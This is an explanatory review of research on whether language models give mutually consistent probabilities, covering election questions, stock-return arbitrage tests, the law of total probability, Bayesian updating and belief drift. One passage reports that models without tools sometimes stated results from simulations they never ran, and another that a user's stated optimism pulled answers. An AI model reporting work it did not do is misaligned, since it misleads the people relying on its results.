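The most detailed comparison with people uses questions about the 2020 US presidential election. Shortly before the vote, Huang and colleagues asked Americans for 78 probabilities each, covering wins by Joe Biden or Donald Trump in three states and combinations of those wins. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, put the same questions to GPT-5. They ran one session for each of 553 participants, in which the model took on that person's age, gender, education and home state. They told it to answer as if the result were unknown, and let it see only its last seven questions and answers, to roughly imitate human memory.

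| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap for one state (Biden wins + Trump wins − 1) | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap for the four outcomes in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" more probable than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" less probable than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

People and GPT-5 also made different kinds of errors. When they broke the conjunction rule, people rated the combination as more likely than both of its parts in 37% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in only 0.5%. GPT-5 favoured Trump by more than 80 points in Missouri and Montana, so it wasn't avoiding errors by giving every outcome similar odds. Knowledge of the result didn't explain its low error rates either, because they fell further, to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions, when Imannezhad and colleagues moved the questions to the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates.

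The model's near-perfect complements are less impressive than they look, because it could see its last seven answers. All six questions about single states came first, so it could find Trump's chance in Ohio by subtracting Biden's from 100%. People also had the related questions close together and still missed by 25 points, so the difference between the model and people is real. But the comparison also favours the model because GPT-5 ran at its default setting, which lets it reason before it answers, even though both it and the people were told to give first impressions.

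GPT-5 sessions with more conjunction errors almost always had more disjunction errors (a correlation of 0.97), whereas the two were unrelated in people (0.03). Imannezhad and colleagues think GPT-5's pattern resembles an early "quantum" model of judgment, in which thinking about one event changes how a person judges the next, but they say the correlation might be an artefact of GPT-5's low error rates.

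A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 gives opposite outcomes probabilities that add up to 100%, which would make the two errors occur in matching pairs. Suppose it gives Biden a 40% chance of winning Ohio and a 42% chance of winning both Ohio and Michigan, which breaks the conjunction rule by two points. It must then give Trump 60% in Ohio and 58% to win at least one of the two states, which breaks the disjunction rule by the same two points. The study didn't check whether probabilities for combined outcomes like these add up to 100%, but error rates of 18.8% and 18.7% are what one would expect if they did.

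Small shifts between answers could produce many of these violations. When Trump is almost certain to win Montana, "Trump wins Montana and Georgia" should be only slightly less probable than "Trump wins Georgia". When the model answered many of the combined questions, its earlier answer for Georgia was no longer in its context, and a second estimate for Georgia a few points higher would break the rule.

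### Confidence in answers with two steps

CoherenceBench, a benchmark by Matta and colleagues, applies the same rules to a model's confidence in its own answers. It tests three properties. Structural coherence means that the confidences in all the different answers to a question add up to 1 and respect the product rule and logical entailment. Faithfulness means that confidence stays the same when the question or the answer is reworded. Usefulness means that confidence is calibrated and is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

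The best-known result concerns questions with two steps, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" The benchmark compares a model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step once it has the director's name. The second task looks easier, so confidence should be at least as high. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, and found that a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was less confident on the easier question 31% of the time. Other models ranged from 14% to 40% on smaller samples. When the Qwen model stated its confidence in words, the rate was only 4.9%, mostly because it reported near-certainty about everything. It often gave several different answers to the same question and rated each as nearly certain.

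The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence, because a coherent forecaster can fail this test. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to David Lynch having directed *Fight Club* and can reliably name Lynch's birthplace. It would then assign about 90% to its answer to the whole question. If it is told that the director was David Fincher, whose birthplace it can't reliably name, the probability it assigns to its answer may drop to 40%. The benchmark counts this drop as a violation, although the model has only updated its probabilities after a mistake was corrected. A fairer test would keep only the questions where the model already answers the first step correctly and with high confidence.

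Sampling noise adds to the problem. If a model's answers agreed 75% of the time on both questions, samples of 16 would by chance show more agreement on the harder one in about 42% of cases. Chance is less likely to explain the large reversals in the data.

Matta and colleagues also conclude that common changes which improve calibration leave structural violations unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed. Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step cut its calibration error by 22% and its error on the product rule by 41%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training on human preferences was slightly better calibrated than the original, but its product-rule error was 15% higher. Step-by-step reasoning hardly changed sensitivity to rewording, which belongs to the faithfulness axis.

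### Three events at a time

A model's probabilities can pass every test on pairs and still contradict each other. Suppose a model gives each of three companies a 50% chance of winning a contract, and no chance that any two of them both win it. The probabilities for any two companies satisfy all the rules, since the chance that one or the other wins is 100%. But the three chances add up to 150%, and they can't total more than 100% if only one company can win.

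Li and colleagues found a milder case in Jev. For each of 160 texts, exactly one of three labels applied. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average, much less than in either set of answers from Qwen3.8-27B. Yet its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. That is an excess of about 0.047 per label, which counts only once in a test of one label and its negation but three times in the sum over all three labels.

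## Does coherence hold up when events are more connected or questions are reworded?

The tests so far each check one rule on two or three events. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability of every event that can be built from four possible outcomes and computed the arbitrage profit over the whole set. They then added events that link two stocks or several days, and changed the prompt in ways that should not affect the probabilities.

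### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025. They gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "below −1" or "not between 0 and 1", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The researchers asked the model each question in a separate session, to imitate different users asking related questions.

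Across the 15 models tested, average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. The highest profit was about 95 times the lowest, while all 15 Brier scores were between 0.1966 and 0.2157.

On average, making a set of answers coherent requires changes of up to about a fifth of a percentage point for GPT-OSS-120B and up to 20 points for Mistral. Answering 50% to all 14 questions would give a profit of 0.25, because the four ranges would add up to 200% and each would have to drop by 25 points, to 25%. Those answers break none of the simplest rules for pairs, but they do badly on this test, and Mistral does only slightly better.

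GPT-OSS-120B's average profit is too large to come from rounding, but its contradictions are very small. The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on only six. Andrews and Sarkar describe the incoherence they found as "often sizable", which is fair for Mistral but not for GPT-OSS-120B, their main model.

The models' Brier scores probably fall in a narrow range mostly because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who only quoted the curve's frequencies would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, and the models all score close to that. Even so, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91). The data were enough to tell apart 101 of the 105 pairs of models by profit, but only 32 by Brier score. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so some of the differences in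 the ranking may come from how much the models reasoned before answering.

### A second stock, or another day

To test dependence, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and asked the 14 questions about each, plus 16 joint questions, one for each combination of a range for stock A with a range for stock B. Without the joint questions, any coherent forecast for A is compatible with any coherent forecast for B, so the profit on both sets of answers together is the larger of the two separate profits. Adding the joint questions raised the profit by 0.0024 on average (95% confidence interval 0.0020 to 0.0030), which is more than the whole profit in the one-stock test. Questions that linked the returns on different days, up to four days ahead, also raised the profit.

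Some increase was likely just from having more questions, so Andrews and Sarkar ran a second comparison with eight questions in every set. Four ask about the ranges for stock A alone, and the other four are joint questions. In a "linked" set, the joint questions divide up a single range of stock A, while in a "dispersed" set, each joint question concerns a different range.

Suppose a model gives a 16% chance that stock A's return is below −1. In separate sessions, it gives 4%, 6%, 6% and 3% for the chance that this happens and stock B's return falls in each of its four ranges. These four joint answers should add up to 16%, but their sum is 19%. A linked set contains all five answers, and a bettor can make 0.03 / 5 = 0.006 from them. A dispersed set contains only one of the four joint answers, say the 4%. Coherence requires only that this answer be no higher than 16%, so the error goes undetected.

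Linked sets had higher profits than dispersed ones, by 0.00097 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days. In the two-stock comparison, the linked sets as a whole use the same 16 joint questions as the dispersed sets. Only the grouping differs, and the linked grouping reveals errors that the dispersed one hides, so higher profits don't mean that the model answered the linked questions worse. These errors still matter to anyone who plans by splitting an event into cases, because such a plan relies on the probabilities of the cases adding up to the probability of the event.

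As with strikes and delays, a forecaster who treated the two stocks as independent would have a profit of zero, even if the stocks tend to fall together.

### Headlines, instructions and idle remarks

Andrews and Sarkar next returned to the 14 questions about one stock and changed one feature of the prompt at a time, again with GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how often each range occurred in the last 60 days | Lower |
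| Tell the model to count those frequencies, then use its judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and quote a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite in one query | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events in one query | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events in one query | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
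| Add an irrelevant remark | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

The first two changes concern the same frequencies but have opposite effects, possibly because stating the frequencies gives all 14 sessions the same starting point. If each session has to count the returns and adjust the result, their estimates can easily differ slightly. A headline creates a similar problem, because each session has to estimate separately how much the news matters. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

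Each irrelevant remark was a note from the person requesting the forecast. One mentioned having had coffee that morning, and another a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes raised the profit. The two with the largest effect were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and one in which the requester admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%.

A small pull towards 70% is enough to do this. If every answer moves one twentieth of the way there, none changes by more than 3.5 points, so a user who sees only one of them would hardly notice. But the probabilities of the four ranges now add up to 109%, and the arbitrage profit is at least 0.0225, roughly ten times the original figure. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that optimism might be real evidence about the stock, but a coherent forecaster who took it as evidence would lower some probabilities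 as well as raise others.

They also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, about four times the average for the next day's return.

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one query, the remaining profit was no larger than rounding would produce. The model can therefore give coherent answers when it gets all the questions together.

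### The same questions in one conversation

*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a similar contrast for world events. Its authors, Filbry, Melo and Gal, took questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and wrote variants to test three rules in ten scenarios each:

- An event and its opposite must have probabilities that add up to 100%.
- In a series of six increasingly demanding thresholds, the probability must never rise.
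- Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rule in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini, for example, gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. It put the chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a direct conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, and the chance of a death toll in "four figures" at 10%.

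The researchers then asked the related questions one after another in a single conversation, so the model had access to its earlier answers. The failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Qwen, the oldest of the three and the only one that does not reason before answering, also improved substantially.

The failure rates across conversations make the models seem more incoherent than they are, because any deviation counts as a failure, however small. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers to two wordings could differ by chance alone. The threshold test is especially easy to fail, since one inconsistent answer out of six is enough.

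Some of the pairs aren't logically equivalent or opposite. One pair asks whether Elon Musk will be "removed" as Tesla's chief executive and whether he will still hold the job at the start of 2027. If he resigned, the answer to both would be no. The paper also treats courts "blocking" a restriction on mail-in ballots as equivalent to "striking it down", although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen's answers of 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down are therefore coherent, but the paper lists them as a contradiction.

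These problems can't explain the worst cases. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, a total of 123%.

### Is there one picture behind the answers?

*From Prompts to Posteriors* attributes the contradictions to the lack of a "persistent common representation". On this reading, a model forms a new picture of the events in each conversation, and these pictures are inconsistent. Alternatively, the model may have a single picture stored in its weights that isolated questions bring out imperfectly. In that case, better questions might recover it. Without such a picture, a user who needs consistent forecasts has to record earlier answers and give them back to the model.

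The improvement within one conversation fits both readings. Earlier answers might lead the model to settle on one picture, or help it express a picture it already had. They might also just give it numbers to do arithmetic with, in which case the improvement would be little evidence for either reading.

Smolin and Wilder have more direct evidence. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five separate times without being told to settle on a number, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in a model's answers for a case came from which piece of reasoning it had just written, so these models form part of their estimate during the conversation, in line with the first reading. But something also carries over between pieces of reasoning, because answers given after one still helped predict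 answers given after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same one. Since each case had only one unknown, what carries over need not include any view of how events depend on each other.

By contrast, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers in the stock experiment were identical in all five passes, even at a temperature of 1. Its contradictions are therefore mostly stable, so a picture that changes at random between sessions can't explain them. The model might form a slightly different picture for each question, but the same one each time that question is asked. Or it might use one picture throughout and distort it in the same way every time, like the pull towards 50% in Zhu and Griffiths's Bayesian sampler.

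A model may not need a lasting picture of the events to give coherent probabilities if each prompt contains enough information to form the same picture again. Potash asked each question in a separate session but included all the evidence in every prompt. The two most coherent models' direct estimates differed by less than two points on average from estimates calculated from their other answers. The ForecastBench questions did not include such evidence.

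Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a reason why training might leave a model without one consistent set of probabilities. Suppose two equally prolific authors wrote the training text, one who always affirms a claim and one who always denies it, and the first wrote 60% of the formal passages and 40% of the casual ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% when the question is formal and 40% when it is casual. More data or a larger model won't close this gap, because predicting the text correctly requires it.

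A model that changes its answer with the user's style may be predicting text well, since style is evidence of who is writing. But Dragonevskiy argues that a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true, so consistent advice requires a different answer. The theorem covers only training to predict text. Chat models also receive later training that rewards other things, which could narrow or widen the gap.

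Dragonevskiy also measured how much small models' answers differed between a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English about the same statement. The average difference was about 30 percentage points for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 4 points for one with 3 billion and 13 points for one with 7 billion. Within a single format, the two larger models looked almost perfectly coherent on most rules, but the largest put nearly every answer close to 0% or 100%, and such answers satisfy many rules automatically. The largest model was consistent about capital cities but not about which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer, where it was presumably less sure of the facts. This matches the theorem's prediction, but Dragonevskiy found the pattern only after the planned analysis and doesn't present it as a test of the theorem.

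The type of question matters as well as its language. Li and colleagues found that the commercial model Jev gives different probabilities for the same labels depending on whether it answers yes-or-no questions about them or chooses among them.

### Must a language model contradict itself?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein makes a much stronger claim, arguing that the design of language models guarantees incoherence between their answers to separate prompts. Suppose that two events, A and B, can't both happen, and that a model gives each of three coherent forecasts a weight, which is the probability it assigns to that forecast being right.

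| Forecast | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A person in this position should report the weighted average, which is coherent too. But Goldstein argues that a language model writes the answer most likely to come next. It writes 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B", it also writes 30%, because the second and third forecasts both give that figure and together outweigh the first.

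Using tickets that pay $100 if an event happens, a bettor can sell this model one on A for $30 and one on B for $40, then buy one on "A or B" from it for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the bettor keeps $40. If the model picks its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it can also give contradictory answers to the same question.

The argument assumes that the model's token probabilities reflect the meaning of the questions, so that its answers about A, B and "A or B" all come from the same three forecasts. It also assumes that the model spreads its probability over several numbers it could write, as in the example, where the most likely forecast has a weight below one half. Goldstein defends this second assumption by arguing that training on varied human text rewards models for spreading their probability over several continuations. The argument does not apply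 within a single conversation, where a model can see its earlier answers and choose the next one to fit them.

Goldstein's model has a coherent common picture, the three weighted forecasts, but its answers don't reflect it, so the argument is a version of the second reading. It fits the contrast between one conversation and many, but so do the other explanations.

Andrews and Sarkar's repeated answers allow a sharper test of whether random choice among forecasts explains the incoherence. If a model picks at random among the three forecasts in Goldstein's example, its answers over many sessions should average 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", so averaging should remove the incoherence. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging helped only a little because the answers hardly varied. The model gave the same answer in all five passes for 95% of questions. If the chance of giving the usual answer were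 the same for every question, it would have to be about 99% to produce that result. In Goldstein's example, that chance is below 50%. This model's contradictions must therefore come mainly from something other than random choice among forecasts.

This stability also counts against the claim that the design of language models makes incoherence inevitable. A model that predicts the next word can still reason in writing before it answers, work out the average, and then give nearly all its probability to "21%". Goldstein considers this possibility and thinks training makes it unlikely, but GPT-OSS-120B already commits to a single number for most of the stock questions. Its numbers still don't quite agree with one another, but the remaining errors are small, and the argument gives no reason why better training could not reduce them.

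The argument may still apply to models whose reasoning varies more. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the model could have reasoned its way to one of several possible forecasts in each conversation and reported that forecast instead of the average. If so, averaging answers over conversations should make those about connected events more coherent. Testing this requires repeating such questions and separating the contradictions that come and go from those that last. Potash separates them by asking each question in three wordings.

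## Do a model's conditional probabilities fit its overall estimates?

A planner who can't judge an event directly can split it into cases. The company waiting for a shipment might estimate the chance of a strike, then the chance of a delay with a strike and without one. By the law of total probability, these numbers settle the overall chance of a delay:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

X is the event and z ranges over the cases, exactly one of which must hold. To test a model, a researcher asks it for every probability in the formula and compares its direct answer for P(X) with the weighted sum of its other answers.

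In the shipment example, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. If a model gives those figures but answers 45% when asked directly about a delay, the gap is 5 percentage points. Gaps can also be measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are about −0.20 for 45% and −0.41 for 40%, so this gap is about 0.20. On that scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%.

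As with other coherence tests, a model can pass this one even if it gets the dependence backwards, such as by giving a 20% chance of a delay if there is a strike and a 60% chance if there isn't.

### Inferring a hidden cause

In October 2026, Potash ran the test on seven models, with LawZero's Scientist AI in mind. That proposed system would average over cases in this way. The prompt never stated which case was true, so the models had to judge that from evidence.

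One item concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Careful news sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and 65% of sources are careful. The prompt also gives the sources' track records and current reports, among them one from the Vigoum Gazette that the plant will not close. On all this evidence, the Gazette has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, which gives

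0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash built four families of such items, each with a true answer that a computer can calculate.

| Family | Evidence in the prompt | What the model must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports on a claim, with track records | Whether one source is careful |
| Diagnostic | An inspection log for a machine | Which of three faults it has |
| HoVer | Reports on the parts of a compound claim | Whether a linking part is true, or whether a source is careful |
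| Causal | Counts of outcomes under two treatments | A background factor that affected both treatment and outcome |

HoVer is a collection of fact-checking claims. Potash replaced the names in it with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. One claim splits into three parts: a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, it publishes a certain author, and that author writes about the Cold War and several other subjects. The whole claim is true only if every part is. Every family except the causal one also has a version that replaces the numbers with phrases such as "most sources are careful".

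Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts, each in a separate call. The table covers the 90 items from the first three families. The second-to-last column gives the gap that remains after correcting for question wording, and the last column gives the average length of the reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Mean gap (log-odds) | Mean gap (points) | Persistent gap (log-odds) | Reasoning tokens |
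|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The gaps almost vanished on source and diagnostic items that stated every number. No model's mean gap exceeded 0.055 on these items, although each group had only five. On HoVer items that stated the numbers, Haiku still had a mean gap of 0.38, while GPT-6.1 Sol's was 0.01. Every model did worst on verbal HoVer items, where Haiku's mean gap was 0.80, about the difference between 50% and 69%.

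Potash concludes that verbal evidence alone isn't the main difficulty. That holds for four of the models, which did worse on HoVer items with numbers than on diagnostic items with words. GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus and GLM did worse on the diagnostic items with words.

In the causal items, models estimate the chance of an outcome if a treatment were imposed. For example, a laboratory charged 500 batteries slowly or quickly, and used slow charging mostly on batteries from a newer, better production line. Of the slowly charged batteries, 59.8% kept most of their capacity. If the laboratory had charged a random battery slowly, regardless of its line, its chance of keeping most of its capacity would have been 52.6%. This figure is the average of the two lines' success rates under slow charging, weighted by each line's share of all the batteries. The models' direct answers almost always matched this calculation.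 DeepSeek and GLM each made one mistake, on the same item. Both gave the raw success rate of the treated batteries, although they had the correct value for every number needed to calculate the answer.

### Right answers and matching answers

Older benchmarks also test whether a model can combine probabilities, but they compare its answers with an answer key. BLInD, the dataset introduced in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (2024), describes made-up events with explicit probabilities and asks for a probability that follows from them. *QUITE* (2024) uses similar problems in more varied language. They are based on Bayesian networks, which represent a joint distribution through variables and the dependencies between them. CLadder asks causal questions in text written from templates.

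A model that answered every question about such a network correctly would also be coherent. If a model makes mistakes, its accuracy score doesn't show whether the wrong answers fit together. These benchmarks also can't test a model on a question whose answer nobody knows.

Models can do very well on problems with a known correct answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* introduces ProteinWorld, a task in which a model identifies fictional proteins from measurements whose probabilities are all given in the prompt. With reasoning switched on, recent models calculated the right distribution almost exactly. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method to use, but models without tools sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini wrote and ran a simulation and came close to the right answer.

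### Contradictions that survive rewording

Some of the gaps in Potash's test come from how the questions are phrased. To measure this, Potash asked 57 of the items in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If a model's gaps on an item are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, averaging over the phrasings would remove the gap. If the gap is +0.3 with all three phrasings, the model's judgments conflict.

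Most items fall between these extremes, so Potash treats each gap as a lasting part plus noise:

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

Here i is the item and k the wording. The spread of an item's three gaps gives an estimate of the noise variance, σ². Averaging three gaps leaves a third of that variance, so the mean square of the lasting part is

average of (mean gap for item i)² − σ²/3

The persistent gap in the table is the square root of this quantity. A model that is coherent but sensitive to wording should score about zero.

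GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap, but wording seems to account for most of GLM's and less than half of Gemini's. DeepSeek has a median gap of only 0.013 but a persistent gap of 0.27, because it is nearly exact on most items and far off on a few. The sample is small for such comparisons. GLM's 95% interval for the persistent gap (0 to 0.25) overlaps Gemini's (0.10 to 0.40). The intervals for GPT-6.1 Sol (0.02 to 0.13) and Opus (0 to 0.14) are nearly the same, although only GPT-6.1 Sol's excludes zero.

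A fixed correction wouldn't remove most of the lasting gaps, because they differ from item to item. On the verbal HoVer items, Gemini's direct answers averaged 0.32 below its weighted sums, while DeepSeek's averaged 0.19 above. A model that overrates conjunctions, as people do, would produce an excess like DeepSeek's, but Gemini's shortfall shows that not all language models have this tendency.

Longer reasoning didn't make the probabilities more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but they also differ from the others in training. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same question within each model, and found that wordings that drew more reasoning led to neither more nor less coherent probabilities.

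For every model, direct answers tended to be less accurate on items with larger gaps, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning of error when nobody knows the answer, though it doesn't show which number is less accurate. The weighted sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer on 39% to 49% of items, depending on the model. When the gap was above 0.5, the sum was closer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

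### Adding up a population

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) applies the same law to groups of people and found that splitting into cases did improve accuracy. The researchers divided a population in two, then kept dividing the parts. They described each subgroup to a model, combined its estimates using the subgroups' shares of the population, and compared the result with the model's direct estimate for everyone.

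For example, a model might estimate that 60% of a city's younger residents and 30% of its older ones support car-free streets. If the younger group makes up 60% of the city, overall support should be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 48%. If the model instead gives 55% for the whole city, its estimates are inconsistent.

The study found widespread contradictions of this kind in frontier models. When prompts described the kind of person the model should answer as, sums over small subgroups often matched human survey data better than direct estimates did. The researchers call this the "macro fallacy" and infer that models contain information about subgroups that their overall estimates don't reliably reflect.

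However, a sum over many subgroups also averages many answers, which cancels some random error even if the model knows nothing special about the subgroups. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the sum with the average of an equal number of direct estimates, each from a differently worded question.

The contrast with Potash's result may come from the weights given to each case. A population's make-up by age or region is often well known, but Potash's models had to infer how likely each case was, and any error in those probabilities carries over into the sum. On the items where DeepSeek was least coherent, its probabilities for the cases were further from the truth than its conditional probabilities.

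A model's overall estimate can be correct even when its conditional probabilities are wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which 80% of one subgroup and 20% of another prefer an option, but a model swaps the two figures. If the subgroups are the same size, the overall figure is 50% either way. The model's answers are then coherent and its overall estimate is correct, but it has the relationship between group and opinion backwards.

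### Updating on evidence

The same conditional probabilities also determine what a model should conclude from evidence. In the shipment example, Bayes' rule raises the 50% chance of a strike to 75% once the shipment is late:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The 50% is the prior, the 60% and 20% are likelihoods, and the 75% is the posterior. A model that gives the same prior and likelihoods but then answers 65% for the posterior is incoherent.

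In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared models' posteriors with those implied by the models' own priors and likelihoods. They measured the difference with an "information processing gap", which is zero for an exact Bayesian update. Some ways of having a model take in evidence gave nearly exact updates, while with others the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often gave better results on the task than exact calculation.

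This can happen when a model's likelihoods are wrong. If the true chance of a delay during a strike is 90%, and the other numbers are right, the correct posterior is about 82%. A model that gives 60% for that likelihood but 80% for the posterior is inconsistent, since its other numbers imply a posterior of 75%. But 80% is closer to the correct value, so forcing the posterior to agree with the other numbers would make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models' probabilistic representations of the world are faulty.

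An extreme likelihood can make the standard very strict. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) includes a test in which GPT-4o and Claude judge who is a doctor and who is a nurse, then learn who performed surgery. Both models treated surgery by a nurse as practically impossible, which implied a 100% posterior probability that the person who operated was the doctor. Both fell short of 100%, GPT-4o by more. But a stated likelihood of zero may be a small number rounded down, so an answer slightly below 100% can be sensible. The order of the questions also changed the answers substantially, particularly for the models.

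Contradictions can build up over a series of updates. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests models on a version of Twenty Questions, in which they ask yes-or-no questions to identify one of 40 target animals. After each answer, the model gives probabilities for the animals it is considering. The researchers also ask it how likely each answer would be for each animal, and multiply these likelihoods to calculate the probabilities it should have given. Without reasoning, the models' stated probabilities were far from the calculated ones after a few questions. Reasoning brought them much closer, and those of Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

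Potash found no benefit from longer reasoning, but every model in that study reasoned at least a little. Being able to reason at all may matter much more than reasoning at length.

The Twenty Questions calculation has its own weakness, because it assumes that the answers are independent once the animal is known. Suppose the animal is a hippopotamus and the questions are "Does it live in water?" and "Is it aquatic?" A model might reasonably give "yes" a 50% chance on each, since either answer is defensible. Whoever says yes to one will probably say yes to the other, so the chance of two yeses is near 50%. The calculation puts it at 25%, so a model that allowed for this connection would look incoherent.

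### Predictable changes of mind

The law of total probability also applies to a forecaster's future probabilities. In the shipment example, news from the port will move the 40% chance of a delay to 60% or 20% with equal probability, so on average it stays at 40%. A coherent forecaster's expected future probability equals its present one, which statisticians call the martingale property. A forecaster that expects its probability to rise on average should raise it now.

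He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes while models reasoned about forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and submissions to a machine-learning conference. Another model read the reasoning and scored how confident it sounded at the start and at the end. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

change in probability = β₁ × starting probability + β₀ + error

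The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive slope means that probabilities that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. With a slope of 0.1 and β₀ of −0.05, a probability of 80% rises by 3 percentage points on average, and one of 30% falls by 2. He and colleagues found such predictable changes across models, subjects and prompts, and call the pattern "belief entrenchment".

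Their score can miss other violations. A model that raised every probability by five points would have a slope of zero, even though its changes would be perfectly predictable. Random errors in reading the starting probability also push the slope down, because a reading that is too high makes the later change look too low. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, corrects for these errors by using the agent's belief from one step earlier.

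A positive slope doesn't show which of the two probabilities is wrong. If a model's first answers are too close to 50%, as in Zhu and Griffiths's experiments, moving them further from 50% could improve them. In the forecasts that He and colleagues could check, though, more entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy.

Another version of the test feeds a model its own answers. Suppose a model has seen a series of coin flips and gives 60% for heads on the next one. If it then generates more flips, its probability of heads may change from flip to flip, but over many runs it should still average 60%. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this rule in artificial tasks of this sort and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

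Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tried ordinary multiple-choice questions with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They told the model to answer the same question again and again within one conversation, and read the probability of each option from its token probabilities. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt at the start removed most of the drift. (They also trained the models to drift less.)

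Llama's accuracy makes it hard to accept Kim and colleagues' suggestion that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't reach immediately. On a test of common sense, Llama chose the right answer 78% of the time when asked normally, but only 50% of the time when they took its answer from the long series. Adding the five answers to the prompt brought accuracy back to 78%. If the probabilities Llama settled on by itself were its true beliefs, its ordinary answers would be far more accurate than its beliefs. More likely, the instruction to keep answering disrupted its answers, and the examples of its normal answers prevented this.

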